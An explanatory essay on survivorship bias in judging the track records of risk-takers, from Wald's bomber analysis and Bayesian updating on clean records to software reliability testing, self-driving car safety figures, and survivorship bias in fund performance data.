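# Survivorship Bias in Judging the Track Records of Risk-Takers

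## Track records, risk and the missing failures

Survivorship bias is the error of treating those who survived a selection process as typical of everyone who entered it. People easily make this error when judging risk-takers. When an investment fund borrows heavily for ten years without collapsing, or a company ships many products with little testing and nobody gets hurt, observers conclude that the risk was small. Sometimes they are right. A long run without accidents is evidence of safety, and without such evidence people could not tell a good airline from a bad one. But collapsed funds stop publishing returns, and a survivor with a dangerous method can have the same history as one with a safe method.

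How much to believe a track record depends on who dropped out, how many did, and how the observer came to be looking at those who remain. With a few assumptions, one can often quantify this. The hardest cases are disasters that would have removed the observers too. "Anthropic shadow", the argument that survivors underestimate the risk of such catastrophes, has its own disputed literature.

### Wald's bombers

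The usual illustration is a story from the Second World War, and Casselman retells the popular version in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*. In 1943 the American military wants to armor its bombers. The returning planes have most of their holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so the officers plan to armor the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, tells them to armor the engines instead, because the planes hit there did not return.

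In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, Wald (1980) works through an invented mission in which 400 planes go out and 359 return. Of the returning planes, 240 have no hits. The other 119 have 202 hits in total, including 78 in the fuselage and only 39 in the engines.

The calculation has two steps. First comes the average chance, q, that a plane keeps flying after a hit. Wald assumes that enemy fire accounts for every lost plane, so 160 planes took hits: the 119 that returned and the 41 that did not. If every hit is equally dangerous, a plane with two hits returns with probability q², a plane with three with probability q³, and so on. Each returning plane with two hits then stands for 1/q² planes that took two hits. Adding these up has to give all 160:

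68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is a q of about 0.85, so an average hit brings down a plane 15% of the time.

The second step compares where the holes are with where they ought to be. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's exposed area, so about 26.9% of all hits should land there. Only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes did. The chance of surviving an engine hit is therefore 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61. The same sum for each part gives this:

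| Part of the plane | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The part with the most holes is one of the safest places to take a hit.

Wald gives a short argument that nobody could work all this out from the surviving planes alone. If a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in the first, the enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may be fatal. The returning planes look identical either way. Choosing between these explanations requires outside information, which Wald suggests getting from the known spread of the enemy's guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they land. He also needed to know how many planes had set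 out.

Even with all of that, the estimate can be imprecise. In another invented example, with 500 planes, Wald's 95% confidence limits for the chance of surviving a hit are 80% and 91%, so the chance that a single hit brings down a plane could be anywhere from 9% to 20%.

Casselman at first found almost nothing behind the legend except the memoranda and two vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who directed the research group. A postscript adds a rejoinder printed in 1980, in which Wallis wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald worked out which parts were vulnerable by assuming that hits fell evenly over the planes. Wallis therefore supports the core of the story, but no witness reports the dramatic confrontation. Casselman also holds that Wald offered the military no advice, which is nearly true, though the last memorandum remarks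 that results like these can guide the placing of armor.

The numbers in popular retellings deserve less trust. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, reports as wartime data that bombers took fire in the fuselage at nearly twice the rate of the engines, that the rest of the plane took even more, and that the fuel systems also took more than the engines. The same order appears in an example by Wald, who labeled his figures hypothetical. Dividing his invented hits by his invented areas gives 1.11 hits per square foot for the engines, 1.55 for the fuel system, 1.73 for the fuselage and 1.80 for everything else. Fighter Sweep's "data" therefore probably come from Wald's hypothetical example.

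Analysts later used Wald's method on data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam, according to the publisher's note to Wald (1980).

### The terms

A track record is the observed history of an actor's results, including the absence of disasters. A clean record is one with no disasters. An actor here is anything that follows a strategy and can suffer a disaster because of it, such as a pilot, a bank, a government or a civilization.

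The hazard rate is the chance per period that an actor's strategy ends in disaster, given that the actor has survived to the start of that period. Wald's 15% is a hazard rate per hit rather than per year. If the hazard rate stays constant at h, the chance of a clean record over n periods is (1 − h)ⁿ. At 15% per hit, a plane has a 72% chance of surviving two hits and a 52% chance of surviving four.

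Exposure counts only the periods or trials in which a disaster could have happened. The 240 planes that flew home untouched are no evidence of how well a plane withstands bullets, because they were never hit. In two missions Wald invented, 80% of the planes return without a hit in one and only 30% in the other, yet the chance of surviving a hit is nearly the same, at 85% and 87%. How often trouble arrives is separate from how well an actor copes with it, and a quiet decade can provide almost no evidence of how well the actor copes.

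The selection rule is the process that decides which actors and records an observer sees. Mechanics on the airfield could count the holes only in planes that landed. Other selection rules are harder to spot. Business magazines profile companies that grew, and databases of funds may drop the ones that closed. The papers on the bombers also went through a selection. Wallis found a box of the group's old documents while moving house and gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses. Casselman reports that DePoy read everything in it and kept only the package by Wald.

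Survivorship bias occurs when an observer forgets how the visible actors were selected and treats them as a fair sample of everyone who started.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for how far evidence, such as a clean track record, should change someone's opinion. It can be explained with a simple example about an umbrella.

Someone in a windowless office thinks there is a 20% chance that it is raining. This starting estimate is the prior. A colleague then walks in carrying an umbrella. She carries one on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, so here it is 80/20, or 4. The prior odds of rain are 1 to 4 (20% against 80%). Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 4 to 4, or even odds, so the updated estimate, called the posterior,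 is 50%.

Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 100 such days, 20 are rainy and she has the umbrella on 16 of them. The other 80 are dry, and she has it on 16 of those as well. So half of the umbrella days are rainy.

If she instead carries the umbrella every day, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her umbrella is no evidence about the weather. Vivid evidence can also have a likelihood ratio of 1, as in an example from Cicero's *De Natura Deorum*, a Roman dialogue about the gods. A friend shows Diagoras, a Greek known as "the Atheist", the pictures in Samothrace that people had dedicated after surviving storms at sea. The friend says that these surely prove that vows to the gods save lives. Diagoras answers that nobody has painted the people who drowned. Every picture would show a survivor whether or not vows worked.

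In Cicero's second story, Diagoras is on a ship in a storm, and the frightened crew blame the weather on the atheist they have taken aboard. He points to other ships struggling on the same course and asks whether each of them is carrying a Diagoras too. The problem is no longer that failures are missing, as they were from the pictures, but that the crew did not compare their ship with the others. To judge whether a trait causes trouble, one also has to look at those without it.

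### Two thousand actors

An imaginary population of 2,000 actors makes this easier to calculate. Half are cautious and face a 1% chance of disaster each year, and the other half are reckless and face a 10% chance. A disaster removes an actor permanently, the rates never change, and one actor's disaster doesn't affect anyone else's chances.

| After | Cautious actors left | Reckless actors left | Disasters in any survivor's record |
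|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 year | 990 | 900 | 0 |
| 5 years | 951 | 590 | 0 |
| 10 years | 904 | 349 | 0 |

An observer who arrives after ten years finds about 1,253 actors, all with clean records. Suppose she picks out the 349 reckless ones and estimates their hazard rate from their histories. Together they have 3,490 years of experience and no disasters, so her estimate is zero, although the true rate is 10%. More such survivors would not help her, since each would add ten more years without a disaster.

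Putting the missing actors back in the count does help. About 651 reckless actors met with disaster, and the reckless group had about 6,513 years of exposure, counting every year that any of them began, including the fatal ones. Dividing 651 by 6,513 gives 10%, the correct annual rate. For the cautious group, about 96 disasters in 9,562 years gives 1%. Wald made the same correction when he counted the planes that set out. It requires somebody to have kept a list of who started.

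In some ways, the model makes the observer's task easier than it is in practice. Real strategies do not come in two labeled kinds, hazards change over time, and a financial crisis can wipe out many funds at once.

### Three different questions

People who argue about a survivor's record are often answering different questions. If one person says a firm's method is dangerous and another replies that the firm is still in business, both can be right.

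An observer might ask how risky this particular survivor's strategy is. In the model, the risk is either 1% or 10% a year, depending on which group the actor belongs to. If the observer already knows that the actor is reckless, the risk is still 10% after ten clean years. If she does not know, the clean record is evidence about which group the actor belongs to.

An imitator should care how risky the strategy would be for a newcomer, which may differ from how risky it is for the survivors. In the model the two are the same, because all reckless actors run the same risk. But suppose that 500 of the 1,000 have a knack for the reckless strategy and face a risk of only 2% a year, while the other 500 face 18%. A newcomer who does not know which type he is still faces a 10% risk in his first year. After ten years, about 409 of the talented actors and 69 of the others remain, and the average risk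 among these survivors is 4.3% a year. The survivors are therefore safer than the 10% figure suggests, but they are a bad guide for the newcomer, who has no particular reason to think that he has the knack.

In the original model, a reckless survivor has a 90% chance of surviving the next year. If the observer cannot tell whether a survivor is cautious or reckless, the chance of disaster next year is about 3.5%. This is an average over the 904 cautious and 349 reckless actors who remain, and it doesn't match the risk of either group's strategy. Outside the model, the forecast also depends on whether next year resembles the past. Wald warned that some influences on a bomber's survival, such as the enemy's type of gun and angle of attack, can change from one battle to the next, and that a prediction of future losses has to allow for them.

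A forecast that a reckless actor will survive can easily be right even when the actor's strategy is terrible. About 314 of the 349 will get through the eleventh year, so anyone who bets on a given one surviving it will win nine times out of ten. Those 314 will then have gone eleven years without a failure.

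## What a record without disasters shows

A track record is simplest to judge when the observer chose the actor before knowing how things would turn out. Suppose a journalist picks one investment fund in 2016 and follows it for ten years whatever happens. If the fund collapses, she records it, so failures can't go missing from her data. Picking a fund afterwards, because it survived, can change the calculation. If the fund she picked in 2016 doesn't collapse, what has she learned?

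### The rule of three

Over ten years, the chance of a clean record, (1 − h)ⁿ, is 90% at a hazard of 1%, 35% at a hazard of 10%, and 5% at a hazard of 26%. A fund with a hazard above 26% would have less than a 5% chance of such a record, so statisticians call 26% the 95% upper bound on the hazard.

To find the bound for any n, set (1 − h)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − h) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

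When h is small, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so h is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for n above 30 and credit it to Hanley. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3% at this level of confidence. For the ten-year fund, the rule gives 30%, a little above the exact 26%.

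The bound is the highest hazard that still fits the record reasonably well, so treating it as an estimate is a mistake. Suppose an old operation killed 5 patients out of 100, and a new one has killed none out of 20. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% for the new operation. Comparing that with the old operation's 5% death rate makes the new one look three times as dangerous, even though it has killed nobody. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in such comparisons, and adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a similar criticism and concludes that it is better to be candid than conservative.

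### Updating on a clean record

To find the probability that the fund is safe, the journalist needs a prior as well as the record, so the rule of three isn't enough. Say she thinks the fund is equally likely to have an annual hazard of 1% or 10%. The chance of a clean year is 99% if the hazard is 1% and 90% if it is 10%, so each clean year gives a likelihood ratio of 99/90, or 1.1, in favor of the lower hazard. After n clean years the ratio is 1.1ⁿ.

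| Clean years | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the hazard is 1%, if the prior was 50% | The same, if the prior was 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 72% | 22% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 87% | 43% |
| 30 | 17.4 | 95% | 66% |

A disaster, by contrast, is ten times as likely under the higher hazard. One disaster would cancel about 24 clean years.

The 72% is also the cautious share of the ten-year survivors in the imaginary population of 2,000 actors (904 out of 1,253). Cautious actors made up 50% of the population at the start, and their share rose because reckless actors drop out faster. An observer who knows only that an actor survived therefore has reason to think the actor is probably cautious, although 28% of the survivors are reckless. People who have just learned about survivorship bias sometimes make the mistake of concluding that such a survivor was probably reckless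 and lucky.

### Rare disasters need very long records

Ten years without a disaster is a decent test for telling a 1% annual risk from a 10% one, but it is nearly useless for rarer disasters. If the two candidates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, ten clean years have a likelihood ratio of 1.009, which raises the journalist's probability for the lower risk from 50% to 50.2%. To get the upper bound on the annual risk down to 1 in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 clean years.

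Engineers had this problem when computers began to control aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They then ask what someone with no prior opinion can conclude from a clean test, and they represent that lack of opinion with a particular "ignorance" prior. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the system has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. By the same formula, a fund with ten clean years has a 91% chance of surviving the next year and a 50% chance of surviving the next ten. The engineers would need a billion clean hours, or about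 114,000 years, to have a 50% chance of a billion more.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, but test budgets rarely allow more than ten.

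Finding and fixing bugs is too slow as well. In one experimental program, the failure rate dropped as the programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that cause failures less often. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

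Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that much faster computers now let engineers simulate very long tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulation can be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on the level of reliability that testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

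### The prior does much of the work

If the record is short compared with the expected time between disasters, most of the final confidence has to come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini describe engineers who want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. Before they start testing, the engineers must already believe that the odds are roughly that good.

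The developer's past successes give only limited support to such a belief. If a method has worked in all n of its previous uses, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, that chance is 6/7, leaving a 14% chance that the next product falls short. Even 6/7 is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

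Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others have worked on conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessors who cannot justify a complete prior. The assessors state only the part they can defend, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Among all the priors that fit this statement, they use the one that gives the least confidence after the evidence, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes. The early versions covered only records with no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents versions that also allow some failures, since AI systems do fail in operation.

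The journalist's two hazards are a worst case of this kind. Suppose the only claim she can defend is that she is 50% confident the fund's hazard is at most 1%, and she wants to know whether it is at most 10%. The least favorable prior puts half the probability exactly at 1% and the other half just above 10%. So whatever the rest of her prior looks like, she can be at least 72% confident that the hazard is at most 10% after ten clean years, and about 95% after thirty.

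Some prior confidence that a system contains no dangerous fault helps an assessor a lot. Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident of this and all the test flights go well. The chance that the same number of further flights will also go well is then at least 97%, however often a faulty version would fail. For ten times as many further flights, the chance is at least 93%.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how regulators can reasonably certify an airliner after test flights that might number only about 1,000, when the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by then. At first, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few of the aircraft are flying. Those months then provide the evidence for the next six. Researchers have since worked out a version of this "bootstrapping" for driverless cars, according to *The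 Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). The first passengers, though fewer than later ones, still take a risk that the evidence has not ruled out.

### Self-driving cars and 275 million miles

The best-known use of the rule of three is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper from RAND, an American policy institute. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had then covered about 1.3 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it was below the human rate,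 would take 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving before sale to show that their cars were safe, as measured by deaths. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reached the mileage by carrying passengers. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so at that pace it passed 275 million in July.

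This does not settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles must include none. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it gives no separate death rate. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car* (August 2026) that a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. The human figure of 1.09 includes every death on the road, whoever was at fault, so a fair comparison probably has to include him, even though few people would blame the Waymo.

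The evidence on injuries is much stronger because there have been enough crashes to make a comparison. Waymo reports about 180 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the about 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

The company calculated these figures itself from crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50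 million miles.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists the study's limits. The cars did not use freeways during the study period, and they often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure in a crash. I think the evidence that these cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong, but the evidence on deaths alone is weaker.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the hazard stays constant, that the trials are independent, and that every disaster gets reported.

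Suppose the fund has a 1% chance of disaster each year for nine years, then borrows heavily and raises that chance to 10%. It still has an 82% chance of ten clean years, compared with 90% if it had never changed. Only the last year is evidence about the new strategy. The same problem arises whenever somebody changes a program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

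A change of surroundings can have the same effect as a change of strategy. Engineers make a "proven in use" argument when they want to rely on a product's service history instead of redeveloping it to a safety standard. The industrial standard IEC 61508, as quoted in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), requires them to show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses the product. But Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, note that people need these arguments when a product moves to a different environment from the one it was made for, where the old hazard rate may no longer apply. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after launch because software that had worked well on the Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

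A record without failures can also be too short. The railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation for the two highest safety levels, and Schäbe and Braband note that it gives no further explanation. By the rule of three, a million hours without a failure show only that failures are rarer than about 3 per million hours. The lower of those two levels requires fewer than 1 failure per 10 million hours, so the record is too short by a factor of 30.

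Evidence from before a change can still be useful. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes methods for using a system's earlier operation as evidence about the changed system, provided that the assessors have grounds to think the change was an improvement.

Outcomes are not independent when failures cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure can make another failure on the next run more likely. If a program fails on 1% of its runs and the runs are independent, it has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the failures are concentrated in rare streaks, and the chance of 300 clean runs rises to 73%. Similarly, ten years of a fund's history during one long boom may be little more than a single trial.

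People also assume independence when they rely on backups. Butler and Finelli imagine separately written versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still probably show no joint failure, so engineers could not tell from a clean result which figure was right. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are hard for every version.

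A clean record is weaker evidence when reporting is incomplete. If observers hear about only half of all disasters, the upper bound on the disaster rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Uneven reporting also distorts comparisons. About 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor contact. Waymo therefore raises the human injury figure, but makes no such correction for serious crashes. The IIHS researchers instead read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. The institute wants a national reporting system to replace this work.

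Underreporting weakens the evidence from a clean record most when reckless actors hide a larger share of their disasters than cautious actors do. Suppose all actors stay in business after a disaster, but reckless actors conceal nine out of ten of their disasters and cautious actors conceal none. If both groups then have a known disaster in 1% of years, a clean record is equally likely in either group, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

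## When picking survivors biases the inference, and when it does not

The journalist named her fund in advance, but most people who judge a track record pick the fund afterwards from those still open in 2026, so they could not have picked one that collapsed. Sometimes this ruins the evidence. In other cases, an observer should conclude exactly what she would have concluded if she had named the fund in advance.

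*Inference About Survivors* (Stambaugh, 2011) gives the clearest account of the difference. It covers funds' returns rather than disasters, but most of the reasoning applies to disasters too.

### A biased average can still be the right estimate

Stambaugh begins by simulating single funds over ten years. Each fund has a true mean return, which is what it would average per year in the long run. Its actual average over the ten years is higher or lower than that because of luck. The true means are spread evenly from −20% to 20%, the returns have a standard deviation of 15% a year, and a fund survives if its ten-year total return is above −10%.

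He then looks at the survivors in two ways. First he takes the survivors whose true mean is 5%. Their average return is 6.3%, 1.3 points too high, because about 15% of the funds with this true mean fail through bad luck, and leaving them out raises the average. Statisticians call such an average biased. If someone could rerun the ten years many times with the same fund and keep only the runs in which it survived, the average of those runs would be higher than the fund's true mean.

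An investor has only one run and doesn't know the true mean. So Stambaugh next takes the survivors that show a return of 5% and averages their true means, which gives 5%. An investor who sees 5% should therefore estimate the true mean at 5%, and subtracting 1.3 points would make her estimate worse.

The two results are compatible because they concern different groups of funds. Every fund that earned 5% a year for ten years survived, whether it was a good fund with bad luck or a bad fund with good luck. The missing funds all did much worse, so their absence cannot change the mix of good and bad funds among those that earned 5%.

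### When a fund survives by beating another

In the second simulation, the funds come in pairs. Only the fund with the higher return in each pair survives, and the investor never learns what the other earned. Some funds that earned 5% are now missing because their rivals earned more. Stambaugh runs this simulation once with a separate true mean for each fund and once with a single unknown mean that both funds share.

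| How funds survive | Average return shown by survivors with a true mean of 5% | Average true mean of survivors that show 5% |
|---|---|---|
| By losing no more than 10% in total | 6.3% | 5% |
| By beating a fund with a separate mean | 5.9% | 5% |
| By beating a fund with the same mean | 7.7% | 2.3% |

The middle column is too high in every row, but the investor needs a correction only in the last one.

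When the means are separate, whether a fund that earned 5% survives depends only on its rival's return, which is unrelated to the fund's own true mean. The survivors are therefore still a fair sample of all the funds that earned 5%.

When the two funds have the same true mean, they differ only in luck, so the survivor was the luckier one. The standard deviation of a ten-year average is 15%/√10, or about 4.7 points, and the higher of two draws from the same distribution exceeds the true mean by 0.56 standard deviations on average. The survivor's record therefore overstates its true mean by 2.7 points on average, so a survivor that averaged 5% has an expected true mean of 2.3%.

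### Commonality

Commonality is how much learning one actor's risk would change the estimate of another's. For Stambaugh's funds, the same definition applies to true mean returns instead of risks. Commonality is complete when two funds share a mean, since knowing one fund's mean gives the other's, and there is none when their means are separate.

Most real cases are somewhere in between, and Stambaugh has a simple model for them. He works with alpha, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to the market and similar broad factors does not explain. Investors often treat it as a measure of the manager's skill. Suppose an investor thinks that funds' alphas scatter around a common average with a standard deviation of σ, and that her uncertainty about the common average itself has a standard deviation of ψ. For her, the correlation between any two funds' alphas is then

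ψ² / (ψ² + σ²)

If ψ is 3 points and σ is 4, the correlation is 9/25, or 0.36. If she learned that one fund's alpha was 10 points higher than she expected, she would raise her estimate for every other fund by 3.6 points.

Stambaugh applies the model to four hedge funds with measured alphas of 10%, 1%, 0% and −5%. Four other funds closed and left no return data. If the investor is certain that all eight have the same alpha but has no idea what it is, she should pool the data. If she ignored the closed funds, she would estimate each survivor's alpha at 1.5%, the average of the four. Accounting for the closed funds lowers that estimate to −1.7%, a correction of 3.2 percentage points. If, at the other extreme, she thinks that one fund's alpha gives no information about another's, she should estimate 10% for the first fund whether or not any others closed.

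The correction grows if the funds also share a style, meaning their unexplained returns rise and fall together. Four survivors whose returns move together provide less information about the common average than four whose returns move separately, so the investor's inferences about the closed funds matter more. With a correlation of 0.3 between the funds' unexplained returns, some of the corrections rise by 2 points or more.

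Oddly, taking the closed funds into account can also make a survivor look better. Suppose the market rose, and the investor believes that funds' exposures to the market are correlated but their skills are not. Funds with low exposure were then more likely to close, so learning that several closed should lower her estimate of every fund's exposure, including the survivors'. She should then attribute more of a survivor's return to skill.

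Statistics can't settle how much commonality to assume, which is a judgment about the subject. Stambaugh thinks a fair amount is reasonable for the stock markets of developed countries, whose economies are alike. He thinks assuming none is defensible for the skill of fund managers, since an investor who finds one good manager may learn nothing about the next.

### When survival adds nothing

Baks, Metrick and Wachter relied on that last case in *Should Investors Avoid All Actively Managed Mutual Funds?* (2001). They evaluated 1,437 American funds, all still operating at the end of 1996, and argued that they did not have to correct for survivorship.

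An investor who already has a manager's returns learns nothing more from hearing that he survived, provided three assumptions hold. First, apart from common movements in the market, one manager's returns are unrelated to another's. Second, learning how skilled one manager is would not change the investor's opinion of any other manager. Third, survival depends only on returns, so a skilled and an unskilled manager with identical returns are equally likely to survive.

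The third assumption would fail if, for example, a fund's owners could read managers' private notes and fired those who had just been lucky. Survival would then be evidence of skill beyond what the returns show. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the general rule that analysts have to model a selection process that depends on values they haven't observed.

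Baks and colleagues also limit their claim to individual managers. A sample of survivors can't show how common skill is among all managers, because the bad ones have left. The argument would also fail if a surviving manager's worst years were missing from his record.

Picking does not always bias the inference, though many people find this hard to accept. Statisticians have argued about a similar puzzle since 1994, when Dawid pointed out that a Bayesian estimate is the same whether the researcher chose its subject in advance or because of the data. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) recounts an example by the statistician Stephen Senn. A company tests several drugs whose true effects have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the measurements add noise with a variance of 4. The estimate of each drug's true effect is then one fifth of its measured effect. A drug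 with a measured effect of 5 has an expected true effect of 1, even if the company picked it because it scored highest.

So the prior already keeps the company from overrating its best result. Stambaugh's investor had a nearly flat prior, which made almost no such correction, but she didn't need one because she considered very high true returns as plausible as ordinary ones.

In a second version of the example, the drugs belong to one class and share an unknown class effect. The estimate for the best drug then also depends on how many other drugs there were and how they did on average. It still doesn't depend on the company having picked the best one. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that the results for one treatment give no information about unrelated treatments, and that a shared prior partly restores the usual intuition that selection matters.

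Stambaugh reaches a matching result for funds. An investor doesn't need to know the rule that closed the funds if she can see their returns up to the day they closed and survival depends only on returns. Picking a survivor afterwards therefore biases the inference when the failures are missing from the data and would have been informative about the survivor.

### The size of the bias in fund data

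Researchers usually measure survivorship bias by subtracting the average return of all funds, including dead ones, from the average return of the survivors. Stambaugh reports estimates from less than 0.5 to nearly 2 percentage points a year for mutual funds. For hedge funds, the estimates are roughly 2 to 3 points.

Liang (2010), in *Hedge Funds The Living and the Dead*, notes that hedge funds report voluntarily, to only a few data vendors, and that studies using different databases have found different estimates of the bias. A fund can also wait until it has had several good years to begin reporting, and the vendor then fills in its earlier returns. Funds that never had those good years may never appear, so even a database that keeps its dead funds can be missing failures.

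The data are better for mutual funds. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American stock funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 1,346 were still operating at the end. About 3.6% disappeared each year. Using only the survivors would overstate the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in a one-year sample, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years.

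The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than after one. Suppose a fund closes when its total return over three years is too low. Each year's return eventually counts in three successive tests, but the latest year's return has counted in only one so far. A longer sample therefore has a larger share of returns that have counted in all three.

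Stambaugh argues that subtracting the full survivorship bias from a surviving fund's own average return is usually too severe. Suppose a surviving hedge fund has averaged 12% and the bias is 3 points. Subtracting all 3 points would be right if every fund, living or dead, had the same true mean, but then the investor should ignore the fund's own 12% and use the average of all the funds. If she thinks the 12% is evidence about this fund in particular, she doesn't believe that all funds are the same, and the correction should be smaller.

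*Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* (2018) proposes a correction that puts the dead funds' incomplete records back into the data and re-estimates the whole distribution of returns, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, rather than a single number.

### False streaks and false recoveries

Leaving failures out of the data can also create patterns that look like skill. In the early 1990s several researchers reported that mutual funds which did well in one period tended to do well in the next. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that dropping failed funds could produce the same pattern among equally skilled funds.

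A toy example has 200 funds, all with an expected return of zero. Each year, half of them gain or lose 1% with equal chances, and the other half, the volatile funds, gain or lose 10% with equal chances. Any fund that loses 10% in a year closes. After two years, all 100 steady funds remain, along with about 25 volatile ones that gained 10% in both years. Among the survivors, the funds with the best first year always have the best second year too.

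Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, looked for a way to tell false persistence from real persistence. In each of 5,000 simulations, they started with 600 equally skilled funds and removed the worst 10% each year for four years, which left 393. When they sorted the survivors into two groups, better and worse, the false persistence appeared as Brown and colleagues had described. With eight groups, the pattern was J-shaped, with the worst group in one year doing better in the next than the groups just above it.

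Survivorship bias can raise the later returns of the worst performers, because a fund with a terrible year is probably volatile, and volatile funds that survive have high average returns once the others have closed. But in data on real mutual funds, later returns rose almost steadily from the group with the worst past performance to the group with the best, and Hendricks and colleagues concluded that the short-run persistence was real.

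A different rule for closing funds can produce the opposite illusion, that bad years predict good ones. Suppose 100 funds each have an even chance of a good or a bad year, and a fund closes only after two bad years in a row. After two years, about 25 have closed. Among the survivors, all 25 funds that had a bad first year had a good second year, but only half of the 50 that had a good first year did.

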